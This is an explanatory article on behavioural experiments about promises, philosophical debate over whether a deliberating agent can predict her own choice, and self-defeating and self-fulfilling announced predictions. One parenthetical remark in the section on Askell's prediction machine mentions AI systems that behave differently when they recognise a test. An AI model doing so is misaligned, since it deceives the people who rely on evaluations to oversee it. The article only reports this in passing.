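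Ismayilov and Potters tested the value of a promise more directly, with 108 pairs at Tilburg University. Every B could write a message, but only half of the messages reached A. Before choosing, B learned whether the message had arrived. The table shows how many B players chose to roll.

| | B promised to roll | B made no promise |
|---|---|---|
| Message reached A | 20 of 34 (59%) | 9 of 20 (45%) |
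| Message did not reach A | 14 of 36 (39%) | 2 of 18 (11%) |

B players who had written a promise that A never saw were more than three times as likely to roll as those who hadn't written one. They did not think that A expected more of them, which suggests that people don't keep promises only to avoid disappointing others. Ismayilov and Potters take the result as evidence that people dislike breaking their word even when nobody has heard it.

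The experimenters randomised which messages arrived, but players chose whether to promise, so the more generous players may have been more likely to write promises. Ismayilov and Potters reply that if players lose nothing by breaking promises that A never saw, every player should write one, since A is more likely to choose "in" after receiving a promise. This argument assumes that players plan quite shrewdly. The experimenters could also read the messages, which might have embarrassed some players into honesty. But Cary Deck and colleagues (2011) obtained results similar to Charness and Dufwenberg's when the experimenters couldn't link choices to people.

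Neither theory predicted that players who promised nothing would also be much more likely to roll if their message arrived. Even among players who handed in a blank sheet, four of the seven whose sheet reached A chose to roll, compared with none of the seven whose sheet did not reach A. These numbers are tiny, but perhaps any contact makes the other player seem less of a stranger.

Expectations may still matter. B players who thought that A expected them to roll were more likely to do so, though this could be because generous people assume that others expect generosity. In *Promises and Expectations* (2017), Florian Ederer and Alexander Stremitzer addressed this problem with an experiment that varied what promisers believed the other person expected. Promisers were more likely to keep their word when they thought the other person was counting on it. This is compatible with the earlier results,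 because Vanberg's and Ellingsen's players were unaffected by the expectations of people to whom they had made no promise.

In the Tilburg experiment, a promise was only a modestly useful guide to what B would do. An A player who predicted that B would roll after every promise and keep the money otherwise would have had a recognition rate of 0.69 and a detection rate of 0.44, a gap of 0.13, which isn't statistically distinguishable from zero. Even so, a promise could help A choose, because "in" was worth about €5.90 after a promise and €4.50 after a message without one, compared with the safe €5. Of the A players who received a promise, 76 per cent chose "in", compared with 55 per cent of those who received a message without one and 31 per cent of those who received no message.

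## Whether you can predict a choice while making it

In the Tilburg experiment, A could use B's message to estimate how likely B was to roll the die. B could also have estimated this from what he had written and how he usually treated people. But B had to make the choice, and some philosophers think this meant he could not estimate what he would do until he had made up his mind.

An act credence is an agent's credence that it will take one of the options it is now choosing among. Suppose it is Friday, Ben has the cash in his hand, and he is wondering whether to repay Ana. If he also thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that he will repay her, his act credence is 0.7. According to the thesis that "deliberation crowds out prediction", a slogan from the philosopher Isaac Levi, Ben can't coherently hold this credence while he is still deciding. Most defenders of the thesis let him have credences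 about repayments that fall due next month, and they let Ana have one about this Friday's. (A neighbouring claim, which *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) sets out, is that even a fully informed observer can't always predict a free agent.)

In *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* (2002), Rabinowicz separates a weak version of the thesis from a strong one. On the weak version, while Ben is still choosing, he can't be certain that he will repay or certain that he won't. Many philosophers accept something like this, because if he is already certain, it is hard to see what he is still deciding. On the strong version, which is disputed, he can't have any credence at all about repaying.

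The claim that act credences are useless is different from the claim that they are incoherent. Ben might coherently be 70 per cent confident that he will repay, even though this doesn't help him decide what to do. In *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, Levi (2007) says he never thought act credences were incoherent by themselves. He calls them a "useless epiphenomenon" in deliberation. On his view, they lead to a contradiction only if we also assume both that they guide bets in the usual way and that principles of rational choice sometimes rule out an option the agent really has.

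### The betting argument

Someone whose credence in rain is 0.7 should pay up to 70 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains, and should sell one for anything above that. Her betting rate is the price at which she would willingly either buy or sell, divided by the prize. In 1926, Frank Ramsey based his account of credence on dispositions of this kind, as Liu and Price (2019) explain in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*. On his view, we measure how strongly people believe something by how far they are prepared to act on it.

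Suppose you are choosing between option A, which is worth 10 to you, and option B, which is worth 8. Someone offers you a ticket that pays 1 if you do A. If it costs 0.99, you can buy it, do A and end up with 10.01 instead of 10. The same reasoning works at any price below 1, so your betting rate for A is 1. You would pay nearly 1 because you can make the ticket pay out, however unsure you were about choosing A before the offer.

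Tickets on B give stranger results:

| Price of ticket | Prize if you do B | Price ÷ prize | Value of B with the ticket | Your best plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.50 | 9 | Refuse it and do A |
| 3 | 6 | 0.50 | 11 | Buy it and do B |
| 97 | 100 | 0.97 | 11 | Buy it and do B |

You refuse the first ticket and buy the other two. No credence in B could explain this, because refusing the first requires a credence of at most 0.5 and buying the third requires at least 0.97. With a credence of 0.6, for example, you would buy the first two and refuse the third. You actually buy whenever the net gain is more than 2, the amount by which A is better than B. Wolfgang Spohn made this point in 1977 and concluded that people have no subjective probabilities for acts they can perform as they please.

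Levi turned the betting argument into an argument about rational choice, which runs as follows:

1. If your credence in an act equals your betting rate for it, you are certain that you will do A and certain that you won't do B.
2. By the weak thesis, an act that you are certain you won't do isn't one of your options.
3. B is therefore not an option, and the principle "choose whatever is worth most" doesn't rule out anything you could have chosen.

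The same would happen in every choice, so principles of rational choice would never exclude any option. Levi thinks they must sometimes exclude one, because otherwise they couldn't guide anyone. So he gives up the assumption that you have a credence about A and B.

### What the bets show

Rabinowicz objects that buying a ticket on A isn't the same as deciding to do A. If you have any doubt that you will do A afterwards, you may refuse a ticket that costs 0.99 and pays 1 if you do A. He compares this to a motorist stuck behind a slow vehicle. It would be good for her to change lanes and accelerate, but if she isn't sure that she will change lanes, she shouldn't accelerate.

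Levi replies that this is the wrong situation. If you are choosing between A and B when you are offered the ticket, you can simply decide to buy it and do A, so you have nothing to be in doubt about. If you have to judge the ticket without being able to settle whether you will do A, you aren't deliberating about A.

Levi seems right about someone who decides on the ticket and the act together. But this makes the ticket a poor test of what she expected before anyone offered it to her. Rabinowicz accepts that a deliberating agent has no proper betting rates for her options, because offering her a bet changes how likely she is to choose each one. He concludes that we can't always measure credences by betting rates, so she may still have credences about her options.

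Similar cases arise outside deliberation. In *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* (2016), Hájek says he is confident each evening that he will fall asleep that night. If he stood to win a million dollars for falling asleep, he would be much less confident, because he would lie awake worrying about the bet. It would be odd to conclude from the bet's effect that he had no opinion beforehand.

Rabinowicz also describes a kind of bet that wouldn't interfere with your choice. Suppose your credence that you will do A is 0.7, and you may agree on a price for a ticket that pays $1 if you do A, without knowing whether you will buy or sell it. At 60 cents, you would expect to gain 10 cents by buying and lose 10 cents by selling. If you guard against the worse case, you will agree only to a price of 70 cents, at which you expect to lose nothing either way. Because you don't know which side you will be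 on, the agreement gives you no new motive to do A or avoid it.

He admits that people are rarely so completely uncertain about which side they will be on. Under Levi's own rule for choosing with this sort of uncertainty, you would also refuse even the fair price. Still, the example shows that an act credence could in principle affect how someone bets. The betting argument succeeds only if a credence is just a disposition to accept ordinary bets, and we can drop that definition and still hold that beliefs guide action.

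Hájek has two good objections to Levi's further argument. First, a rational person needn't be certain that she is rational, since her past mistakes are evidence that she sometimes isn't. Second, even if she is certain that she will choose the best option, she may not have worked out which one it is. Suppose she is comparing job offers from two universities, and one adds $10,000 to the salary. She would naturally think she is more likely than before to take that job, although she hasn't finished comparing the offers and could still choose either.

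In the example with A and B, you already know that A is worth 10 and B is worth 8. You have nothing left to deliberate about, so it isn't surprising that you would bet on A at almost any price. Levi's argument is much weaker while you are still working out what the options are worth, which is when people usually deliberate.

### Freedom and self-knowledge

Another group of arguments concerns what it is to be an agent. Immanuel Kant held that we can regard a human action either as a natural event with causes or as free. Some later philosophers have applied this contrast to deliberation. Jennie Louise, in a 2009 discussion that Hájek quotes, considers one such argument. When I deliberate, I assume that I can act on my reasons, but when I predict my action, I seem to assume that I am just an object moved by causes outside my control. On this argument, I would contradict myself if I did both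 at once.

Hájek rejects the second assumption. Ana may predict that Ben will repay her because she thinks he will consider his reasons and see that he ought to. She needn't think of him as an object pushed around by causes. If her prediction is compatible with his freedom, his own prediction that he will repay could be too.

Huw Price has argued that an agent has no evidence about her present choice from her own point of view, and that her authority over the choice overrides any prediction. Hájek thinks the agent usually has more evidence than anyone else. Ben knows how he has treated lenders in the past, and only he can notice if he is slightly inclined to keep the money. If he has special authority about what he will do, that seems to be a reason for him to have a credence about it, and for Ana to be less sure of hers.

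But it is odd to think that Ben could find out whether he will repay by studying his own inclinations. Liu and Price (2019), in *Heart of DARCness*, explain this oddity with an idea from the philosopher Richard Moran. If somebody asks you whether you believe that it is raining, you look out of the window rather than examine your mind. The question about your belief is "transparent" to a question about the weather, meaning that you answer the first by answering the second. You couldn't use this method to find out what you believed last Tuesday, or what someone else believes now.

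Moran thinks the same is true of choices. If somebody asks Ben what he will do with the money, he normally answers by considering whether to repay Ana. Once he has decided, he knows what he will do, and Ana can rely on what he tells her. He learned it by deliberating, whereas she would have had to infer it from evidence if he hadn't told her.

Liu and Price give the example of a guest at a bed and breakfast. The owner asks him whether he will have toast this morning, and whether he expects to order toast tomorrow. He answers the first question with a decision and the second with a forecast. But if she asks whether he will have toast this morning and whether he *expects* to order it this morning, the two questions are the same from his point of view, and he can answer only by deciding whether to have toast.

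Because of transparency, an agent's knowledge of her own choice has a different source from an observer's. It is less clear that transparency removes her credence about what she will choose. You may believe that it is raining while you look out of the window to check, and Ben may be fairly confident that he will repay while he thinks about whether to. Hájek adds that people can have credences without attending to them, so Ben needn't stop deliberating to study himself in order to have one.

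Liu and Price accept much of this. They point out that Ben might carry a phone that calculated the probability of each of his choices from his records, and that if we counted Ben and the phone as one agent, that agent would have act credences. They think the phone isn't part of the agent who matters here, because it doesn't share responsibility for what he decides. They also allow that he may keep a record of what he thought before deliberating, and that someone may want to call this record a credence. But they claim that, while deliberating, he has no credence about his choice reached by treating himself as an object of study.

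### The gap in the middle

If the strong thesis is right, an agent's credence about a choice disappears when they start deliberating and returns when they decide. Suppose that at noon you think there is a 50 per cent chance that you will drink red wine with dinner. At seven you start to consider the wine list, and you no longer have any credence about it. At five past seven you choose the red, and you are now certain. Hájek objects that nothing you learned at seven justifies losing your noon opinion, since the usual rule is that people should change their credences only in response to evidence.

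He also thinks you can compare the likelihood of some options while you are choosing. You are more likely to have red wine than to have red wine followed by port, and much more likely to do either than to order a glass of petrol. If you can rank these possibilities, it is hard to see why you could not give them numerical probabilities.

Liu and Price answer that similar gaps occur whenever it takes time to revise an opinion. They imagine that Miss Marple was 75 per cent confident before lunch that the butler was guilty. At lunch she discovered important new evidence, and she is still thinking about it. Saying she is 75 per cent confident would be misleading, but she hasn't yet arrived at a new figure. A deliberating agent may be in the same position.

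This answers the complaint that such gaps would be bizarre, but it doesn't show that they must occur. Miss Marple could have a rough estimate as she walks and revise it several times before tea. Her case also differs from the diner's because she has new evidence. Liu and Price rely on transparency to explain why deliberating has a similar effect without new evidence.

### Resolving to do something difficult

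A harder example than choosing wine may better show why the thesis attracts people. In *Deliberation and Prediction* (2016), Vavova borrows one from Berislav Marušić. A woman is considering whether to train for a marathon, but she has kept only about 30 per cent of her past exercise resolutions. If she resolves to run, she seems to be either insincere or irrational, like a couple who promise to stay together although they know how many marriages end in divorce.

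Vavova compares a woman who might give up training for a race with a fit man who is sure to train but needs a place, which the organisers allocate by lottery. Each has a 30 per cent chance of running, so a bookmaker should offer the same odds on both. But the runners themselves shouldn't think about their chances in the same way, because the woman controls whether she keeps training, while the man can't influence the draw. If she treats giving up as bad luck, she misjudges what she controls and may also make giving up more likely.

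Vavova therefore accepts that predictions play a different part in deliberation, but not that deliberation removes them. A smoker who wants to quit needs to know how often people fail. If he ignores this, he may try without help during a stressful month. She suggests two ways credences might reflect the different part predictions play. The woman might be more than 30 per cent confident that she will run, because running is up to her. Or she might accept the 30 per cent figure but regard it as less well established than the lottery odds.

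The first suggestion is hard to accept. Her earlier resolutions were also up to her, yet she kept only 30 per cent of them, so her record already reflects whatever advantage her freedom gives her. The second is more promising, since she may have reasons or plans this time that she didn't have before. But months of training involve many later choices, and most defenders of the crowding-out thesis accept that she can have credences about those. The marathon example therefore shows that people shouldn't use their own record as an excuse, but not that they lack act credences about the choice in front of them.

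### Do act credences do any work?

Spohn had a simpler argument for the strong thesis. To decide whether to repay Ana, Ben should consider what would happen if he did and if he didn't, and how much he would like each result. How likely he is to repay her is irrelevant to the decision. Spohn thought that if act credences play no role in choosing, it makes no sense to attribute them to anyone.

Rabinowicz replies that Ben may have had good evidence on Thursday about what he would do on Friday. Even if his Thursday estimate is useless once he starts deliberating, he has no reason to discard it unless it does harm. It may even help him deliberate efficiently, since he needn't consider buying lottery tickets if he thinks there is almost no chance he will do so and the idea doesn't appeal to him. Spohn answered that this concerns the process of deliberating, and that decision theory isn't a theory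 of that process.

Hájek borrows another reply from Edward Elliott. On the orthodox account, how much you want rain tomorrow is irrelevant to your choice of act if you can't affect the weather, but you can still prefer sunshine. So a decision theorist can leave something out of her calculations without denying that people have it.

The philosopher James Joyce agreed in 2002 that nobody should reason "I will probably do this, so I should do it", and that an act's probability should play no part in calculating its value. But he thought an agent's credences about her own acts were essential for understanding agency. An agent who thinks an act is under her control believes that if she decides to do it, she will. Joyce argued that if she has this belief and also has credences about what she will decide, she must have credences about what she will do.

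Joyce also responded to the worry that a free agent could believe anything she liked about her choice. Ben's confidence that he will decide to repay tends to cause him to decide that way, so he has evidence for his belief as soon as he holds it. For Joyce, deliberation consists of changes in this confidence. As Ben comes to think that repaying is better, he becomes surer that he will decide to repay, and he has decided when he is certain. Until then, he is free to set aside other evidence about what he is likely to do, such as his past record.

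Liu and Price think that Joyce and Levi disagree mainly about words. Joyce counts a growing intention as a kind of belief, and Levi doesn't. Both think that a deliberating agent shouldn't decide what to do from evidence about what she usually does. Liu and Price describe this common ground fairly, but some choices depend on how likely the agent thinks she is to take each option, and then it matters whether she has probabilities for her options.

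### Death in Damascus

Allan Gibbard and William Harper published the best-known example in 1978. A man in Damascus learns that Death will be waiting for him tomorrow in either Damascus or Aleppo. Death has already chosen the city by predicting where the man will be, and is very good at such predictions. The man can stay or go to Aleppo, and he will survive only if he avoids the city Death chose.

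Suppose Death is right 90 per cent of the time, whichever city the man chooses. Let *x* be the man's credence that he will go to Aleppo. Then his credence that Death is in Aleppo should be

0.9*x* + 0.1(1 − *x*) = 0.1 + 0.8*x*.

If survival is worth 1 and death is worth 0, a causal decision theorist values each city at the probability that Death is in the other one.

| Credence that he will go to Aleppo | Credence that Death is in Aleppo | Value of going to Aleppo | Value of staying in Damascus |
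|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.82 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.82 | 0.18 |

Whether he is inclined to go to Aleppo or stay in Damascus, he has reason to think that Death is in that city, so any firm decision gives him a reason to reverse it.

Brian Skyrms (1990) modeled how such deliberation could settle. The man first works out the average value of his two options, weighted by how likely he thinks he is to take each. If *x* is 0.9, the average is about 0.24. Staying is worth 0.82, more than the average, so he becomes somewhat more confident that he will stay. He then recalculates with his new credences. If he adjusts them in small steps, *x* settles at 0.5, where the two options look equally good. If the journey to Aleppo reduces the value of going by 0.1, *x* settles at about 0.44 instead. Frank Arntzenius (2008) treats the credences at which the agent settles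 as the decision itself, although the man must still be in one city or the other tomorrow.

An evidential decision theorist doesn't need *x* to decide. If the man goes to Aleppo, Death is there with probability 0.9, and if he stays in Damascus, Death is there with probability 0.9, so his chance of survival is 0.1 either way. He is indifferent if the journey is free, and stays if it costs anything.

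If the strong thesis is true, the man has no credence about where he will go. He can't have one about where Death is either, because any credence about Death's location implies a value of *x* when Death's accuracy is fixed at 0.9. The causal decision theorist then has no probabilities to calculate with. Calling *x* an intention rather than a belief, as Liu and Price's reading of the dispute might suggest, doesn't avoid this, because the man still needs a probability for where Death is, and that probability implies a value of *x*.

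This seems to be the best answer to the charge that act credences are useless. It also qualifies Joyce's claim that they have no part in evaluating acts. The man's likely choice is evidence about where Death is, and Death's location affects what the man's options are worth. He doesn't reason that he should go because he is likely to go.

Levi would reply that we should give up causal decision theory. He accepts theories that evaluate an act only by how likely its consequences are *given* that act. These theories don't require act credences, and they give the same values as evidential decision theory. Levi still rejects Richard Jeffrey's version of evidential theory, which assigns a probability to every proposition, including those about the agent's own acts. Jeffrey also used the standard definition of the probability of a consequence given an act, which is the probability of both divided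 by the probability of the act. That fraction has no value without act credences. But Hájek and others treat conditional probabilities as basic, so an evidential theorist can do without the fraction.

Levi also denies that Newcomb's problem is a proper decision problem. Descriptions of it often give the probability that a player will take one box if the predictor has forecast one box. To work out how likely the million is if he takes one box, the player also needs a probability for each forecast, and together these numbers imply an act credence. This objection doesn't apply if he starts with the predictor's accuracy given each choice, as in the calculation with *a* and *d*. Causal decision theorists don't need an act credence in Newcomb's problem either, since they take both boxes however likely the million is to be there. The difficulty arises only in problems like Death in Damascus, where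 neither option is better in every state.

A forgetful driver can also need an act credence. Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein (1997) describe one who has to leave a motorway at the second of two identical exits but can't remember at an exit whether he has already passed one. To judge whether this is the second exit, he needs to estimate how likely he was to drive past the first. But he would have been in the same state of mind there, with the same evidence and aims, so his estimate of that choice is also an estimate of the one he is making now.

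### Players who assign probabilities to their own moves

Game theorists often assume common knowledge of rationality, which means that every player is rational, every player knows this, every player knows that every player knows it, and so on. Each player then knows that she herself is rational. If Ana is playing a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma and accepts that only defection is rational, she can infer that she will defect. By the weak thesis, cooperating is then no longer an option for her, so she has no choice to make.

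Frederic Schick proposed a simple repair in which Ana must believe that Ben is rational, that he believes she is, and so on, but needn't believe that she is rational herself. Rabinowicz notes that this is enough for most reasoning about games in which players move once, because each player only needs to predict the others.

Robert Aumann's argument about correlated equilibrium (1987) is harder to repair. In a correlated equilibrium, players follow signals from a common source, and none of them would gain by ignoring her signal if the others follow theirs. For example, suppose a traffic light lets Ana go and stops Ben half the time, and does the reverse the other half. Aumann assumed that all players begin with the same probabilities as one another for each combination of moves. Here Ana and Ben would both assign 0.5 to "Ana goes and Ben stops" and 0.5 to "Ana stops and Ben goes". Ana goes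 only in the first combination, so she assigns a probability of 0.5 to her own move.

One could say that Ana holds this probability only before she sees the light, while her choice is still in the future. But Levi thinks the thesis rules out common probabilities of this kind, and he considers this one of its important consequences. Rabinowicz didn't know whether Aumann's result could hold without them. Hájek adds that game theorists also use the probability that a player will make a move by accident, and assume that each player knows this probability for herself as well as for others.

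Act credences can also affect whether people cooperate. In the earlier example, two act-utilitarians could move furniture for a charity if they both went to the station. Ben should go if he thinks Ana is more than 30 per cent likely to be there. Suppose he believes they think so much alike that she has a 90 per cent chance of making the same choice as him, whichever he makes. If his credence that he will go is *x*, his credence that she will go is 0.1 + 0.8*x*. This is more than 0.3 whenever *x* is more than 0.25.

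If Ben uses causal decision theory and starts out more than 25 per cent confident that he will go, then going looks better to him. That makes him more confident that he will go, and so more confident that Ana will. If he starts below 25 per cent, by the same reasoning he stays away. An evidential decision theorist would go in either case, since the pair can expect to do 9.3 units of good if he goes and 5.7 if he doesn't. So if Ben uses causal decision theory, whether the furniture gets moved can depend on what he first expects himself to do. Someone else might be able to change that expectation by telling him what they expect him to do.

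## What happens when people learn what is predicted of them

If someone tells Ben that they expect him at the station, he may become confident enough to go, and the prediction will have helped make itself true. It can also have the opposite effect, because some people dislike being predictable, and a poker player or a general can lose a lot by it.

### A man who defies every prediction

In *Does deliberation limit prediction?*, the philosopher Amanda Askell imagines a machine that predicts with 99 per cent accuracy what people will do next. One of the test subjects, Bob, is a rebel. When he learns how likely someone thinks he is to do something, he does it only if they put the chance below 50 per cent. The machine is 99 per cent accurate about Bob as long as he hasn't seen its prediction. The researchers then ask the machine what Bob will do after reading its answer.

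Suppose the question is whether Bob will press a button. If the machine answers 50 per cent or more, he won't press it, and if it gives a lower figure, he will. Its answer is therefore always wrong by at least 50 percentage points. Its good record doesn't help, because the researchers compiled it from people who hadn't seen the predictions. (Test results can mislead in a similar way about AI systems that behave differently when they recognise a test.)

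Askell traces the problem to three assumptions:

- Prediction: there is a process that accurately predicts the outcome of any process.
- Rebellion: there is a process that, given a prediction of its own behaviour, always does something else.
- Co-implementation: someone can run the two together, so that the rebel receives the perfect predictor's output.

These can't all be true. If the rebel receives a prediction, Rebellion implies that he does something else, so the prediction is false, but Prediction implies that it is true.

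The halting problem in computer science has the same structure. Suppose we had a program that could tell whether any program would eventually stop or run forever. We could then write a second program that uses the first to predict its own behaviour and does the opposite. Either prediction would be wrong, so the first program can't exist. Here we have to give up Prediction, because anyone who had the first program could easily write the second. In the grandfather paradox, where a time traveller tries to kill his own grandfather, most people instead give up the equivalent of Rebellion and conclude that he must fail.

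Bob seems more like the rebel program than the time traveller, since nothing obvious stops a person from doing the opposite of what he reads. In *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, Jenann Ismael describes a trivial machine that does this. It takes a prediction of whether it will output 0 or 1, and outputs the other. One could give up Co-implementation and say that the predicting machine will break down whenever the researchers try to show Bob its answer, but we have no independent reason to expect this. Askell is willing to accept that nobody can always predict agents like Bob, even with full information. She doesn't find this very troubling, because it happens only when the prediction affects the outcome being predicted.

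### Working out the prediction without being told

Philosophers discussed such limits long before Askell. Karl Popper argued in 1950 that a predicting computer is limited in what it can predict because it is itself a physical system. Donald MacKay argued in 1960 that even if an observer could calculate from the state of your brain what you will choose, you couldn't simply accept the result before choosing, because believing it would change the brain state the calculation was based on.

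In *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, Scriven (1965) argues that some people can prove a predictor wrong even if he never tells them the prediction. An insurance agent who turns down a driver with a terrible record reveals what he expects, and the driver may then drive more carefully. Someone who knows everything the predictor knows about him can work out the prediction without such a hint. Scriven calls a person "contrapredictive" if he cares more about surprising the predictor than about any difference between his options.

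Suppose a person who always does the opposite of what is predicted of him has to turn left or right. He knows all the predictor's information and has time to work out what follows from it before he chooses. If the information implied that he would turn left, he would realise this and turn right, so the prediction would be false. The same is true if it implied that he would turn right. The information therefore implies either a false prediction or none at all. Adding the fact that he is contrary doesn't help the predictor, because he knows that too.

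A contrary person could also toss a coin, which would leave a predictor with a one-in-two chance of guessing right. Scriven thought his own argument showed something stronger. "Secret predictions are still predictions; unmakable ones are not," he wrote. The researchers can predict what Bob will do if they keep the prediction from him, but in Scriven's case they can't make a prediction even in secret.

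Scriven considers the objection that if we knew everything about a person, he would have to do what we predicted. He replies with an experiment in which someone announces whether Scriven will turn his head left or right, and Scriven does the opposite. The announcer is only guessing, but each guess has an even chance of matching what an all-knowing psychologist would have predicted. The chance that no guess has matched is one in four after two rounds and less than one in a thousand after ten. Since Scriven defies every announcement, by then he has almost certainly defied at least one that matched the psychologist's prediction.

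All of this is compatible with human choices having causes. Ismael's machine is deterministic, and anyone who knows how it works and which prediction it received can predict what it will do. Similarly, an onlooker who sees Bob receive the prediction "10 per cent" can be confident that he will press the button. If determinism is true, the laws of nature and the earlier state of the world, including what Bob reads, determine his act. But determinism doesn't guarantee that there is a prediction that would remain true after he read it. Scriven took determinism to mean that we can explain a choice afterwards, and he thought his argument was compatible with that.

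### Lewis and Richardson's reply

David Lewis and Jane Richardson found a gap in Scriven's argument. In *Scriven on Human Unpredictability* (1966), they point out that the predictor and the "avoider", their term for the contrary person, both have to finish their calculations. If the predictor runs out of time, he has simply failed to predict this person, and a faster predictor might succeed. If the avoider runs out of time, he doesn't learn the prediction and can't defy it.

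The predictor and the avoider are each trying to work out what the other will calculate, so the amount of work each needs to do depends on how much the other does. Scriven assumed that both could have enough time. But suppose that copying someone's calculation always takes longer than the calculation itself. An avoider who can do 2,000 steps might copy a predictor who can do 1,000, but this predictor can't finish copying the avoider. If the predictor can do 4,000 steps, he may finish while the avoider doesn't. They can't both finish, however many steps each can do. Two programs that each begin by running the other get stuck in a similar way.

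Lewis and Richardson accept that for any predictor, there could be an avoider who defeats him. They deny that any avoider could defeat every possible predictor, which Scriven needed to show that a choice could be unpredictable in principle. Scriven could imagine an avoider who puts off choosing until he has finished calculating, however long it takes. But we could then imagine an equally patient predictor, and unless both can finish, neither ever would. Lewis and Richardson don't think endless calculation is possible even in principle. They treat Scriven's argument as a proof that his hidden assumption, that both can finish, is false.

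This seems a successful reply to Scriven, but it doesn't help Askell's machine. Bob needs hardly any calculation to defy the machine's prediction, because he only has to read it. Working out a prediction and then reversing it wouldn't help the machine either because, as Lewis and Richardson note, the avoider defies whichever prediction the predictor finally settles on.

### When an announced prediction can come true

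Most people don't respond to predictions as Bob does. Economists and political scientists have asked whether a forecaster can account for the effect of announcing a forecast and still be right. In 1928, the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that this was impossible for economic forecasts. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) reports that he thought any forecast with enough authority would change the activity it was about, and so invalidate itself.

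Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, and Herbert Simon, writing about elections in the same year, showed that this doesn't follow. A forecaster needs to find a fixed point, meaning a prediction that stays true after people have heard it and responded. Suppose that people are less keen to vote when they expect a high turnout, and that announcing a turnout of *x* produces a turnout of 0.8 − 0.5*x*. Announcing 80 per cent produces 40 per cent, and announcing 40 per cent produces 60 per cent. The announcement comes true if

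*x* = 0.8 − 0.5*x*, which gives *x* = 0.8/1.5, or about 53 per cent.

At least one fixed point exists if turnout responds continuously to the announcement, meaning without sudden jumps. Turnout must lie between 0 and 100 per cent, so an announcement of 0 can't be too high and an announcement of 100 per cent can't be too low. As the announcement rises from 0 to 100 per cent, the resulting turnout must therefore equal it at some point. Grunberg and Modigliani used a more general theorem by the mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer, which also covers forecasts of several quantities at once.

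A correct announcement can exist without the forecaster being able to find it. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, stresses that Grunberg and Modigliani's forecaster has to know how people will respond, including how far they will believe the forecast. If half of the voters ignored forecasts and 60 per cent of that half voted, while the other half responded as before, the correct announcement would be 56 per cent instead of 53.

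A forecaster may be able to find a correct forecast by trial and error. If she announces 80 per cent at the first election and the previous turnout at each later one, her forecasts will be 80, 40, 60, 50 and 55 per cent, and each error will be half the size of the one before. But if turnout were 100 per cent minus the forecast, she would alternate between 40 and 60 per cent forever after an initial forecast of 40, although 50 per cent would have been correct. Similarly, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe how, when developers repeatedly retrain a machine-learning model on behaviour its predictions have influenced, the model reliably settles down if people don't react too strongly and the measure of error meets certain mathematical conditions.

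There can also be more than one correct announcement. Palacio-Vera contrasts "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect most others to do, with "trackers", who do the same. Drivers avoiding a busy road are hermits, and depositors in a bank run are trackers. If trackers believe a forecast of a bank run, they may cause one, even though a forecast of calm would also have been correct if they had believed it. Ana and Ben are trackers when they decide whether to move furniture together, so either announcement would come true if they believed it. A forecaster can therefore have a perfect record in such cases and still decide what happens, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call "steering" as opposed to learning.

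### Responses that jump

Bob's response has no fixed point. He is certain to press the button if the announced probability is below 50 per cent, and certain not to if it is 50 per cent or higher. The announcement therefore never equals the actual probability that he presses it, which jumps from 100 per cent to zero at that threshold.

Scriven argued that voters can respond in this way too, since the expected winner changes when the forecast crosses 50 per cent. Suppose 55 per cent of voters support a candidate, but some of them, 10 per cent of all voters, will desert her if a forecast shows her winning. She gets 45 per cent if the pollster forecasts a win and 55 per cent if the pollster forecasts a loss, so either forecast would be wrong. If only 3 per cent of voters would desert her, the pollster could correctly forecast that she will win with 52 per cent. Economic forecasts can fail for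 other reasons. In *On the predictability of economic events*, Jordan (1980) found that even in otherwise well-behaved economies, there may be no statistically correct public prediction unless it uses a very narrow class of data.

Forecasters can partly get around a jump by choosing announcements at random. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that this can make forecasts right on average however people respond. With Bob, the machine could toss a coin each time to decide whether to announce 49 or 51 per cent. He would press the button whenever it announced 49 per cent and never when it announced 51. Over many trials, the average forecast and the share of trials in which he pressed the button would both be about 50 per cent. Perdomo also shows that a forecaster can learn to make such predictions from experience, without knowing in advance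 how people respond.

But these forecasts can be almost useless. Bob's average is correct, yet each announcement is about 50 points away from what he does. Perdomo gives an example in which people respond to a forecast *p* by acting with a probability slightly above *p* when *p* is at most 0.5, and slightly below it otherwise. Announcing figures close to 0.5 at random is right on average but does not help predict who will act. If the forecaster announced 0, people would act 1 per cent of the time, so the forecast would be wrong by only one percentage point. A forecaster who wants to be useful may therefore do better to accept a small systematic error than to be right on average.

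### Predicting yourself and reacting to the result

Askell notes that Bob could be both the predicting machine and the rebel if he were very good at predicting his own choices and inclined to do the opposite of what he predicted. Philosophers disagree about whether he can have a credence about a choice while he is making it, but he could make the prediction just before he starts to deliberate.

Bob can react to a forecast of his own choice only if he finishes the forecast before he chooses. The forecast then influences his choice, so he has to account for its effect while he is still making the forecast. If he tries to do this by working through all his later reasoning in advance, he has to include his reaction to the forecast, which he can't do without already knowing the result. He can avoid this problem with a shortcut, such as asking what he usually does. That will work if he doesn't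 mind being predictable, but no shortcut will be accurate if he always defies the forecast.

Bob's forecast would be easier to get right if he made it after deciding. Askell suggests that if Bob couldn't help forming an accurate prediction between intending to act and acting, he could never rebel against his own predictions. However, the forecast would come too late to help him choose.

People who react less strongly than Bob can look for a fixed point, a forecast that is still correct after they have reacted to it. Suppose Ben is 90 per cent likely to repay Ana if he is sure that he won't, because the thought alarms him into setting the money aside. If he is sure that he will, he becomes careless and is only 60 per cent likely to repay her. If his chance of repaying falls steadily between these extremes as his confidence rises, then confidence *x* that he will repay gives him a 0.9 − 0.3*x*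 chance of doing so. The two match at about 69 per cent. He should revise that figure if he learns more about how he reacts.

The man choosing between Damascus and Aleppo also settled at a fixed point. He had good reason to react to his own forecasts, whereas Bob simply enjoys being contrary. Joyce warned against treating an act's likelihood as a reason to do it, but Askell thinks even Bob needn't be making a mistake. She replies that if Bob takes pleasure in defying predictions, it isn't fallacious for him to consider what he or others expect.

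### Rational opponents who never learn to predict each other

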